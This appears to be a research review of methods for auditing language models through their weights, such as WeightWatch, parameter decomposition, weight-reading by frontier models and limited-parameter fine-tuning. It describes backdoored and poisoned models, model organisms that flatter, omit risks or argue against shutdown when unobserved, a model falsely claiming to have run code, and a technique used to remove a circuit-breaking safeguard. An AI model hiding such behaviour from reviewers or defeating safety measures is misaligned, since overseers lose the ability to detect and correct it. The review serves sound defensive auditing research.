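Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93 to 100%, but the result for the adapter with three alternative triggers is well below that range. They suspect that "2024" and "OpenAI" were already common in the ordinary conversations, so the ranges had widened to include them. If so, the weakness is general, since an attacker could choose an everyday phrase as the trigger. But this may not fully explain the result, because when they trained a similar adapter with three invented words, the share flagged before the response rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end rose only to 69.7%.

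Detection also depended on how well the attacker had trained the backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiments, poor training data left some models incoherent. When training changed all the weights, WeightWatch caught only 56% and 73% of backdoor uses for two of the three trigger types. With better data, those figures rose to 100% and 93%.

On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch did far better than BEAT, a method that only observes a model's responses. BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. Measuring how much the fine-tuned model's activations differed from the base model's caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model and 11.5% on another. Ordinary safety training also changes how a model processes harmful requests, and looking at separate directions can distinguish that change from a backdoor, while a single measure of distance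 can't.

The second set of tests involved unlearning, or training a model to lose knowledge of a topic. WeightWatch flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books. It also flagged 95.4% of harmful requests in a model trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such requests. For a model that had unlearned dangerous biology and hacking, the figure was only 36.2%.

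The system can also use these directions to change the model's behaviour. Subtracting the part of an activation that lies along a flagged direction moves the model's processing back towards what it was before fine-tuning. Doing this to the biology model restored 77% of the accuracy it had lost on a test of hazardous biology, although the more aggressive settings this required also affected 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The technique can also help someone remove a safety measure. In the circuit-breaking model, combining it with a short prompt raised the success rate of harmful requests to 82%, compared with 9.6% for the strongest earlier attack listed.

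Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown behaviours in three ordinary chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through the models, collected those that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and asked another model to describe what they had in common. Several of Qwen's directions concerned emoji. On 50 new prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. None of OLMo's directions received a label about politics, although politics made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of its fine-tuning data.

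This kind of search can only find a behaviour that occurs somewhere in the million conversations, so a backdoor stays hidden if nobody types the trigger, even though the directions are correct. WeightWatch also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the decomposition to the fine-tuned weights alone, it caught every triggered prompt for two of five models, but for another it caught about 7% at a false-positive rate of nearly 10%, which is no better than chance. They add that their method is not secure against an attacker who knows about it. Reordering the model's internal dimensions would make the subtraction meaningless, although the enormous weight difference would itself be suspicious.

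### Splitting all the weights into components

A weight difference doesn't show what the base model already did. Parameter decomposition tries to break up all of a model's weights into parts that each do a small, recognisable job. Like singular value decomposition, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with one input direction and one output direction. Singular value decomposition computes its components from the matrix alone and can't produce more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition allows more, and training selects them by what they do when the model processes text.

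*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) sets out criteria for a good decomposition of a model's weights. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. They should also be minimal, meaning that the model needs as few of them as possible for any particular input, and each should be as simple as possible. Without the simplicity criterion, the entire model would count as a decomposition with one component. The paper also requires that the components a given input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

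The last requirement is meant to catch components that cancel each other out. If one component raises the probability of a word and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both has no effect. A test that removed everything at once would wrongly suggest that the model used neither. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as important.

To decide what matters for an input, the method trains a second neural network alongside the components. At every token, this network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each component by a number m between g and 1 and adds the results to make a temporary weight matrix:

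W′ = Σ m_c × component_c, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A component with an importance of 1 must keep a multiplier of 1, while one with an importance of 0 can have any multiplier from 0 to 1. If the model's predictions with W′ differ from its original predictions, training adjusts the components and the importance values. An earlier version of the method chose the multipliers at random. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the permitted multipliers that change the predictions most.

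These importance values depend on the text as well as the weights. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The second "bank" probably matters more than the first for what comes after "manager", so the same component can be important at one and not at the other. The earlier method could not always make that distinction because it computed importance for each token separately. Christensen and Smith therefore added an attention mechanism to the importance network to take the surrounding words into account.

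Christensen and Smith also tested the earlier, random version in a case where they knew the right answer. They trained a tiny transformer to find an earlier copy of the last token and repeat what followed it. To do this, the model must first record, at one token's position, which token came before it, and then look up that record from the last token's position. The decomposition recovered both steps. They then applied the method to GPT-2-small, using only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. It found 96 active components, including two in the first feed-forward layer that responded to parts of Bryant's name. Suppressing these two sharply reduced the probability of "basketball" and had little effect on other facts.

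Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, though a very small one, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 main matrices into 38,912 components, leaving out the token tables. Training left only 9,972 of these components in use, and processing an average token required 205 of them, or about 2%. Some components had roles that a person could describe, such as contributing to a detector for "it" followed by a form of "to be". As a proof of concept, the researchers used these findings to manually edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

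With all the components in place, the reconstruction's average prediction error was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. When the researchers removed most of the components and kept only those that the importance network selected, the error rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they applied the importance values. The original model had passed that level after about a tenth of its training. Text from the reduced model still looked similar to the original in most cases, but what the reduced model lost could include unusual behaviour that an auditor would care about.

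The requirement about removing components in any combination was only partly met. After 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers, the difference from the original predictions was 0.83 on a standard measure. After 160 steps it was 25.3, so components the method had judged unimportant could badly damage the output in the wrong combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable. Even so, the importance values are estimates that hold under moderate testing, and they do not prove that a component has no effect.

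### Using activations to choose the components

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argued in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) that the weights alone don't determine the right decomposition. The same matrix can be the sum of many different sets of components, and nothing in the matrix indicates which set corresponds to operations the model performs on text. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), uses the activations to choose among these sets.

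ASPD learns to describe the activations as combinations of features, each active on only a few tokens. Every feature has its own weight component, which is switched on only when the feature is active. Training also requires the active components to reproduce the output of the matrix being studied. VPD instead evaluates its components by the model's final predictions, so in a deep model the training signal has to travel back through many layers.

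Cao and colleagues compared ASPD and VPD on one matrix from each of three models, using two billion tokens of text for training. To measure whether components were interpretable, they gave a language model four passages that activated one component and one that activated a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, the score was 62% for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the same as guessing. VPD's components also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for ASPD.

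The largest model in the comparison, Qwen-3-8B, has more than a hundred times as many weights as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, but the comparison covered only one attention matrix in one layer, which is not enough to explain the whole model. The figures for VPD also come from the developers of a competing method, who applied VPD to a kind of model for which its inventors had not published settings. The figures still support the general point that a decomposition guided only by the final output can fail in a larger model, and they suggest that parameter decomposition is closer to activation-based interpretability than its name implies.

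### Language models that read raw weights

Rikiya Takehi and his collaborators at MIT, who reported that GPT-6 Astra could recognise a Pong-playing network from its weights, made the broader claim in November 2026 that Astra could read and write the weights of small networks "natively". They reported that a network written by Astra scored 517 points in a version of the game Breakout, compared with 25 for a network they trained in the usual way. They also reported that Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the model's weights.

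Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated some of these experiments within days. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also read the weights of four game-playing networks, three times each, and named the correct game every time. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the correct answers depended on the arrangement of the weights.

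The dispute is mostly about what these successes mean. Goworek and colleagues cite Matthew Honnibal, who pointed out that only three of the MIT experiments used raw weights alone. Astra could run code in all the experiments on language models. Another critic found that the edit behind the mathematics result mainly stopped the small model from getting stuck in loops. The comparison network for Breakout was probably weak. Other researchers have reported scores of about 679 with ordinary training, though they may have counted points differently.

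The weights of some networks were also easier to write and read than those of others. Astra's Breakout network used only 815 of its 20,486 possible weights and worked like a short program. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it back into Python without running the network, and both versions chose the same move in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. A game-playing network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, and Goworek and colleagues consider it almost impossible to separate the exact functions of a trained network's parts. They also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, and the network was about 50% accurate. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit was 82% accurate.

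In trained game networks, much of the information is in the first layer. In the MIT set-up, each first-layer weight corresponds to a known square of the game board and a known type of object. Weights for squares where an object never appears stay close to their starting values, so a simple heat map of the first layer shows where the paddle or the maze is.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games to test whether Astra could identify more than the layout. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. Astra was extracting real information from the weights about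 where things were, but an auditor usually needs to know what a model will do.

### Finding a poisoned model without running it

The same team then tested the application that matters most for safety, which is detecting a poisoned model from its weights. They gave Astra two small language models, each with 190 million weights, as plain text files that it could read but not analyse with code. One model was clean, and the other had learned from poisoned training data to write gibberish whenever it encountered a certain keyword. They told Astra that one of the two was poisoned and asked it to identify which one.

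| Task | Astra's correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona, paired with a harmless one | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, paired with a harmless one, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| The same, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

Astra's ten correct answers out of ten are less decisive than they look, because it gave the same evidence every time. A few special tokens that hardly ever appear in normal text had well-developed entries in the poisoned model's token table but looked untrained in the clean model's. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but their developed entries were probably a side effect of training on the gibberish, which included tokens from the whole vocabulary. An attack that made the model write fluent propaganda might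 not leave this trace. All ten runs also used the same pair of models, which were trained separately from the start and therefore differed in many ways.

Someone guessing would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, and Goworek and colleagues do not treat that score as good evidence of better performance than chance. The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, so the differences between the two were small and spread across all the weights. Astra usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early.

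The adapters gave a language model one of four personas. Two were harmless, such as explaining everything as if to a child. Of the two malicious ones, one always lied and the other ran a scam. Guessing would produce 23 or more correct answers out of 32 only about 1% of the time. But the test used only four adapters, so the result mainly shows that Astra could distinguish these particular adapters, and it relied on general signs such as which layers had changed most. It never identified what the malicious adapters did. For adapters with a backdoor, its answers were no better than chance, and it did not find a trigger in any run on any task.

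Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. On the malicious adapters, it was right 14 times out of 32. All of these results come from a three-day project, and two of the models under study, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote most of the code. Other researchers should therefore check the results before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

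### Reading, calculating and remembering

A model that gives the right answer about a network may not have worked it out from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* shows how familiarity with public datasets can help. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers, with no tools and no information about the categories. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of animals and vehicles. When the researcher moved the vehicle categories to different output positions, Opus found the group in its new place, but it named the individual categories according to the usual order and got every name wrong. It also described a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy as one trained on animal photos. Most of these results come from single runs.

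Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, more directly compared reading with calculating. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with brain haemorrhages, and built an artificial pattern into the data, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high. Then they asked Astra to describe what each network computed.

Without tools, Astra recovered the pattern in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered the two-value pattern in one of three runs, and its estimates of the effect's strength ranged from zero to more than twice the true value. Astra had planned a full calculation but could not do it by hand, so it used an approximation around an average patient. When it could run code, it was right in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights.

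At that stage, Astra did equally well in the runs with code whether it could see the network's weights or could only query the network for predictions about patients of its choosing. A network with 20 inputs is easy to test thoroughly, so the same may not be true of a language model, where nobody can try every prompt. Still, the result shows that ordinary testing can sometimes achieve what might otherwise be credited to having the weights. In a related task, where deaths in one group of patients had gone unrecorded, a well-designed script without any language model matched the other GPT models.

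Liu and Yang reordered the internal units of two very small networks and reversed the signs of half of those units, which changed every weight but not what the networks computed. Astra described the same relationships as before, so it was not simply matching patterns of numbers. A frontier model can work out the function of a network from its weights when there are a few hundred of them, but the smallest language model in the Turing Institute's tests was about half a million times larger.

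### Fine-tuning a small share of the weights

An auditor may suspect that a model has a particular behaviour without knowing what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a test for this situation. The test is based on the idea that a model that already has a behaviour, even if only in rare circumstances, needs less training to show it openly than a model without it.

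The auditor collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but allows only a random fraction p of the trainable weights to change. At intervals, another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new questions. The auditor repeats the process with all the trainable weights free to change and computes

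R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable weights

A value near 1 means that changing a small part of the weights was enough. This could just mean that the behaviour is easy to learn, so the auditor also tests models that lack the behaviour, or tests the same model for other behaviours it is not thought to have.

Kane and colleagues built five model organisms, which are models with known hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, leaving out obvious risks and arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the system prompt included a statement that nobody would review the responses. For each model, they also trained a control that never had the behaviour. They could not tell the two groups apart using ten standard ways of provoking a model into revealing hidden behaviour, with 100 responses each. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights produced higher scores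 in the model organism than in its control for all five behaviours.

They then removed the controls and trained every model organism on examples of every behaviour. In four of the five, the model's own hidden behaviour emerged most readily. The exception was laziness (doing only part of a long task), which none of the models learned well from limited fine-tuning. The choice of p also mattered, because with too few weights the models learned nothing, and with too many the controls learned the behaviour as well. Useful values usually fell between 3% and 25%, but an auditor would not know the best one in advance and would have to try several.

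The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven more model organisms from AuditBench, a collection other researchers built to test auditing methods. One had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation, and they trained it on responses that dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. The test still distinguished all seven from the original model, most clearly with 10 to 20% of the adapter weights. The team chose these seven partly because they showed their hidden behaviours clearly, so the method might do worse on the rest of the collection.

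The results most relevant to real audits concern behaviours that nobody planted. An earlier search through many prompts found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code it has not run. The same search found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter weights free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This fits the proposal, although safety training may also have made anger and drug recommendations harder to learn, whether or not they were hidden in the model.

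A test on Google's Gemma3-27b-it avoids that problem because the comparison behaviours were harmless. Gemma tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. In one experiment, it reached nearly its full level of distress with 5% of the adapter weights, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence. In another experiment, which compared Gemma with two other models, recovering the distress took between 15% and 25% of the weights. The threshold for a single behaviour evidently varies between experiments, so only comparisons within the same experiment are very informative.

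This method changes some of the weights, without reading them, and measures how far the outputs move. That gives an indirect measure of how close the model already was to the behaviour. The method depends on the auditor thinking of the right behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit, where the auditor might have hundreds of suspicions to test and would have to run several rounds of training for each.

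### What each method needs

All but one of the methods above combine the weights with text that the studied model processes: ordinary conversations, training text or examples of the suspected behaviour. The exception, in which a language model reads the weights unaided, has the weakest results on language models.

| Method | Weights it needs | Text the studied model must process | Other requirements | What the method provides |
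| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeightWatch | Fine-tuned model and its base model | Many ordinary conversations, then each conversation to check | None | A flag when a conversation strongly activates, or suppresses, something that fine-tuning changed |
| Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) | One model | Training text, then each text to explain | A second network to estimate importance | The weight components that matter at each token |
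| Activation-supported decomposition (ASPD) | One model, a matrix at a time | Two billion tokens in the published tests | A learned set of activation features | Weight components linked to those features |
| Reading by a language model without tools | One small network, or a suspect model and a clean one to compare | None | A frontier model as the reader | A description of a small network, or a guess at which of two models is bad |
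| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | One model that the auditor can train | Examples of a suspected behaviour and test questions | Control models or behaviours, and a grader | How easily the model learns the behaviour compared with the controls |

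## Whether in-context changes escape weight analysis

Suppose an auditor could explain what every weight in a model does, which none of the methods above comes close to achieving. The auditor would still be unable to tell from the weights whether a user had talked the model into adopting a persona that morning. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context: y = f(θ, c).
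2. A pure weight analysis takes only the weights as input. Call its result A(θ).
3. An in-context change leaves θ as it was.

The analysis therefore returns the same A(θ) before and after the change. A better method would return a more informative result, but that result would also be the same both times.

In one hypothetical session with Llama 3.3 70B, a user asks where it was born and it replies that it is an AI. In another, the user first supplies 15 of the biographical facts from Berczi and colleagues' experiment, and it answers as Hitler. The weights are identical after both sessions. Subtracting one set from the other would give only zeros, and the weights file would have the same checksum, a short string calculated from a file's contents to check whether it has changed. A program that reads only this file therefore can't distinguish the two sessions.

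The second premise excludes most of the methods in the previous section, because they need text for the model to process as well as the weights. It covers a language model that reads raw weights without tools, and the first step of WeightWatch, which computes its directions before it receives any conversation. The third premise is true by definition, but it applies only to deployed systems that keep their weights fixed, and some experimental systems don't.

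### Occurrence, content and susceptibility

The argument shows that a pure weight analysis can't distinguish two sessions with the same model. It doesn't show that the weights contain no information about in-context changes. If a model has started giving reckless financial advice, an auditor might ask about:

- occurrence: has something in this session's context changed the model's behaviour?
- content: what did the context teach the model to do?
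- susceptibility: does the model tend to change in this way when it meets this kind of context?

To establish that an in-context change occurred, someone has to compare what the model did with what it would otherwise have done. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) makes this comparison by running each interaction twice. The control run has a neutral prompt and, if the model uses a tool, a neutral tool response. The second run is identical except for one intervention, such as a hint from the user or an instruction planted in the tool's response. The paper then tests how well monitors can predict whether the intervention changed the model's behaviour. The model's weights are the same in every run, so apart from chance, any difference between the two runs must come from the text.

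Weight analysis also can't show what an in-context change consists of. If one prompt defines the invented word "blick" as red and another defines it as blue, the model can use the word correctly in both sessions. Its weights are the same in both, so examining them can't show which definition it received.

The one exception would be an analysis that proved no context could make a model write working malware. It would also prove that the model wrote none in this session or any other. But none of the methods in the previous section can provide such a proof for a language model.

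Susceptibility is different because it doesn't depend on what happened in any particular session. For a behaviour B and a class of contexts C, one way to define it is

S(θ) = share of the contexts c in C for which f(θ, c) shows B

Once the auditor has chosen B and C, S depends only on θ, so anyone with the weights could in principle calculate it by running the model on every context in the class. In practice, there are far too many contexts. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and a context length of 512 tokens, which allows 50,277⁵¹² full-length contexts, or about 10²⁴⁰⁷.

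Auditors therefore estimate susceptibility from a sample, as Liu and colleagues did when they measured misalignment after demonstrations of bad advice. Sampling works well for common effects. If only one context in a million produces the behaviour, an auditor needs about three million random contexts for a 95% chance of finding one that does. For a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, the proportion could be far smaller. The information is in the weights, but extracting it may take too much computation.

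Even if we knew exactly how susceptible a model is to in-context behaviour changes, we would not know how often they occur. The chance that a session contains a change is roughly the chance that it contains the relevant kind of context, multiplied by the model's susceptibility to that context. The first factor depends on what users type, which can't be learned from the weights.

### The objection that every response is already in the weights

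The main objection to the argument is that a context can't make a model do anything its weights don't already make possible. On this view, the persona and the reckless advice were already in the model, and a good enough weight analysis would find them.

There is good evidence that the weights determine how a model uses its context. In Singh and colleagues' earlier experiment, small transformers gained the ability during training to learn from their context, then lost it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues traced a similar change to particular weights. They gave a similar labelling task to a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each prompt contained two labelled images of handwritten characters and a third to label. The third always showed the same character as one of the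 first two, so the model could again either copy the label or remember it.

Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the model was copying a label from the prompt or using one stored in its weights. Early in training, it mostly copied, giving the swapped label. By the end, it gave the original label. However, it could hardly produce the original label when the prompt didn't contain it, so it was using its weights to choose between the labels in the prompt. The researchers call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning".

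The same prompt therefore had opposite effects on an early and a late version of the model. The second layer did much the same job in both versions, attending to a label and copying it to the output. The change was in the first layer, where attention heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The researchers then built models that combined the token table and first layer from one point in training with the second layer from later points. In these models, the balance between copying and remembering stayed as it had been at the earlier point.

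This supports the objection on susceptibility. Whether a prompt can override what the model remembers depends on the weights, and in this small model the researchers could identify the layer responsible. But the final weights are the same whether or not a prompt's labels have been swapped, so the experiment gives no reason to think that the weights could reveal whether a swap occurred or what it contained. Singh and colleagues discovered the two strategies by giving the model test prompts and measuring where its attention went, rather than by inspecting the weights alone.

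### Predicting susceptibility without any inputs

Kabra and colleagues tried to look for backdoors, a special case of susceptibility, without using test prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, to answer questions about much smaller transformers. This "oracle" received each row of a small transformer's weight matrices as if it were a token, followed by a question such as whether the transformer had dead neurons.

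The training set contained about 4,400 small transformers with ten kinds of deliberate defect, none of them a backdoor. The researchers tested the oracle on 50 clean models and 50 with backdoors of four types. They combined its answers to 13 questions into a suspicion score and compared it with a hand-made statistic computed from attention's value and output matrices. The figures below are the probability that a method ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

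| Type of backdoor | Oracle | Hand-made statistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger at the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to evade statistical detectors | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, with a training signal 50 times weaker | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic did slightly better on the backdoor it was suited to and no better than guessing on two others. The oracle was more consistent, with an overall score of 0.81. In a separate test with only the first type, it scored 0.93 and caught 94% of backdoored models, but it also flagged 20% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged models would have one.

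The small transformers had about 2,000 weights each, and Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would require far too much computation beyond a few million weights. They also acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical traces that tend to accompany backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism itself.

An earlier part of the project illustrates the difference. The researchers tried to teach Qwen to predict a small transformer's output. When Qwen had to calculate a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. Accuracy rose to 99% when they split the calculation into five passes and left the non-linear steps to ordinary code, but Qwen and the code were then effectively running the small transformer together. An oracle that started from this training was worse at detecting backdoors, scoring 0.73 instead of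 0.81.

Testing with prompts also has limits. Kabra and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptography to construct backdoors that no efficient method can trigger without the secret. Reading the weights might be the only way to find such a backdoor, but Kabra and colleagues think this would require an oracle that carries out parts of the model's calculation, and their oracle does not do this.

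A model's tendency to imitate bad examples in a prompt is probably harder to detect from its weights than a backdoor. Nobody planted the tendency, so there may be no particular trace of planting, and an auditor may have no comparison model that is identical except that it lacks the tendency.

### The Turing completeness of prompting

The objection is most convincing when a context selects something the model already has, such as knowledge of a famous person. But a context can also contain instructions for something new. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove an extreme version of this. They construct one transformer of fixed size, Γ (gamma), that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in a finite number of steps. For each such function φ, there is a prompt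 π for which

readout(generate(π · tokenize(x))) = φ(x) for every input x

The dot means that one text follows the other. *Tokenize* converts the input into Γ's vocabulary, *generate* is Γ's usual token-by-token generation, and *readout* extracts the answer from Γ's output. The prompt depends on the function but not on the input. It can't be a list of answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. Γ can't have memorised all the functions either, because there are infinitely many. *Tokenize* and *readout* run too fast to compute all the functions on their own.

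Qiu and colleagues achieve this by treating the prompt as a program. The program runs on an imaginary computer with two endless tapes, A and B, divided into cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. It has instructions to move left or right along a tape, to write a 0 or a 1, to jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a 0, to jump if it holds a 1, and to halt. This is enough to run any program that an ordinary computer can run. A simplified example, which leaves out the start and end markers and the special encoding of inputs, is

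```
A?+++@   A1   #   A0   #
```

The first instruction means "if the current cell of tape A holds a 1, jump forward three instructions". The others are "write 1", "halt", "write 0" and "halt". The program therefore changes a 0 to a 1 and a 1 to a 0.

Γ runs the program by writing down each step, as current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the cell holds a 0, Γ writes a slash to show that it did not jump, then `A1`, then `#`. The tapes exist only in this written record. At every step, Γ uses attention over the prompt and the record to determine the next instruction and the current cell's contents. The system needs a vocabulary of only 23 tokens. A calculation that takes an ordinary Turing machine t steps takes Γ at most about t log t, so using one transformer for everything adds little computation compared with building a new one for each task.

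An auditor who understood Γ's weights completely would know that Γ executes whatever program is in its prompt, but not which program that will be. The weights are the same whether the program sorts a list or breaks a cipher. Checking whether Γ is susceptible to a given behaviour would not help, because for every computable behaviour there is a prompt that produces it.

The result also affects methods that have access to the context. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Γ can run any program, so no procedure can use its weights and prompt to determine, for every prompt, whether it will finish, and sometimes the only option is to run it and wait.

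The theorem is much weaker evidence about the language models people use. Qiu and colleagues chose Γ's weights by hand, so their proof does not show that training would ever produce an interpreter like it. They also replace the usual softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the best match, split equally if there is a tie. Their main proof assumes exact arithmetic, but they calculate the necessary precision in a separate result. The attention scores that Γ has to distinguish can differ by as little as about 1/I⁵, where I is the total length of the text. Ignoring constant factors, that means about 50 bits per number for a text of 1,000 tokens and 100 bits for a million, while language models often run with 16.

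Γ also needs unlimited room to write down its steps. A real model has a maximum context length, so it can only process a finite number of texts, and in principle someone could try them all. Turing's proof does not apply to such a finite system, although checking 10²⁴⁰⁷ contexts is still impossible in practice.

Finally, trained models have habits and refuse some requests, whereas Γ follows every valid program. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues tested, for example, ignored the bad examples in their prompts. A real model's responses are therefore probably more predictable from its weights than Γ's. The theorem rules out a method that could predict everything any transformer will do from its weights, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's or Claude's behaviour a method could predict.

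### Known directions and components in a new context

The argument does not apply to methods that combine weights with activations, because they also take c as an input. If a prompted persona strongly activated something that fine-tuning had changed, WeightWatch could flag it. Parameter decomposition might show that different components are important once the model has adopted a persona.

Zhong and Raghunathan report some evidence that weight analysis can pick up prompts designed to change a model's behaviour. In their search through a million conversations, ten of the labels for Qwen's directions mentioned jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), as did five each for OLMo and Llama. One of Qwen's directions peaked on users' attempts to create personas without restrictions.

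These labels describe what the conversations had in common, not whether the model's behaviour changed, so they don't test whether WeightWatch detects in-context changes. A jailbreak that the model refused could score just as highly as one that worked. The researchers also cut each conversation to 1,500 characters, which would leave out most of a prompt with dozens of examples and nearly all of a long discussion.

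The way WeightWatch sets its normal ranges helps it find backdoors but might make it even less useful for detecting in-context changes. Zhong and Raghunathan say that their method, unlike most backdoor defences, can distinguish a planted trigger from a universal jailbreak (a text that defeats a model's refusals on almost any topic). The ordinary conversations they used to set the normal ranges already included jailbreaks. If a direction peaks on jailbreaks, those earlier examples widen its range, so WeightWatch may not flag the next jailbreak.

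A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the weight difference. Its directions may miss unusual behaviour when a prompt relies on abilities from the original training that fine-tuning didn't change, such as learning from examples.

Parameter decomposition covers all of a model's main matrices, so it doesn't have this gap. However, the two detailed case studies in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper examine how a small model chooses a gendered pronoun and closes a bracket, not how a prompt changes its general behaviour. The model's 512-token context would also be too short for many of the prompts described earlier.

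The procedure for grouping components looks for those that tend to be important at the same token. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it therefore misses mechanisms whose parts work at different tokens. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Induction heads are a standard explanation of simple in-context learning, and the small model that Singh and colleagues studied used them to copy labels from its prompt. The analysis could still find the individual components, but the grouping might not show that they belong together.

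If decomposition worked well enough, it could also help to predict responses to contexts nobody has tried. Bushnaq and colleagues want explanations of separate inputs to combine. If the model needs one set of components for input x₁ and another for x₂, running it with both sets should give nearly the original output on each input. By adding more inputs, a researcher could build a general account of the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

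Researchers could test this directly by setting WeightWatch's ranges with ordinary conversations and then giving the model the same harmful answers as demonstrations and as documents, as Liu and colleagues did. A useful method would flag sessions more often when the model's behaviour changed than when the same text produced no change. The experiments with backdoors and unlearned topics do not answer this question, because training had put the behaviour into the weights in all of them.

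### Hard cases

Several common ways of changing a model's behaviour don't fit neatly into either category. The table classifies them by where the relevant information is and whether the model's weights differ between affected and unaffected sessions.

| Case | Where the information is | Do the weights differ between sessions? | What a pure weight analysis could find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor trigger | The response is in the weights and the trigger is in the context | No | Possibly the backdoor, but not whether anyone has used it |
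| Prompted persona | The cues are in the context and knowledge of the character is mostly in the weights | No | At most, the model's susceptibility |
| System prompt | In text that the developer adds to each session | No | At most, how the model tends to treat such instructions |
| Memory file | In notes that an application saves and adds to later sessions | No | Nothing about what the notes contain |
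| Trained soft prompt | In a separate file of trained vectors | No, for the main model | Nothing about the soft prompt, unless the auditor also has its file |
| Weights updated during use | In weights that change as the model reads | Yes | Possibly occurrence and some content, if the auditor has a copy from that session |

A backdoor is the easiest of these to misclassify, because an auditor who compares the model with its base version will find a weight difference. That difference comes from training. The trigger doesn't change the weights, so they are the same whether or not the backdoor is active.

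System prompts and memory files are part of the context, because the system supplies them to the model as text each time. Their effects can still look like permanent features of the model, since they can affect thousands of sessions. How long a change lasts is therefore a poor guide to whether it is in the weights.

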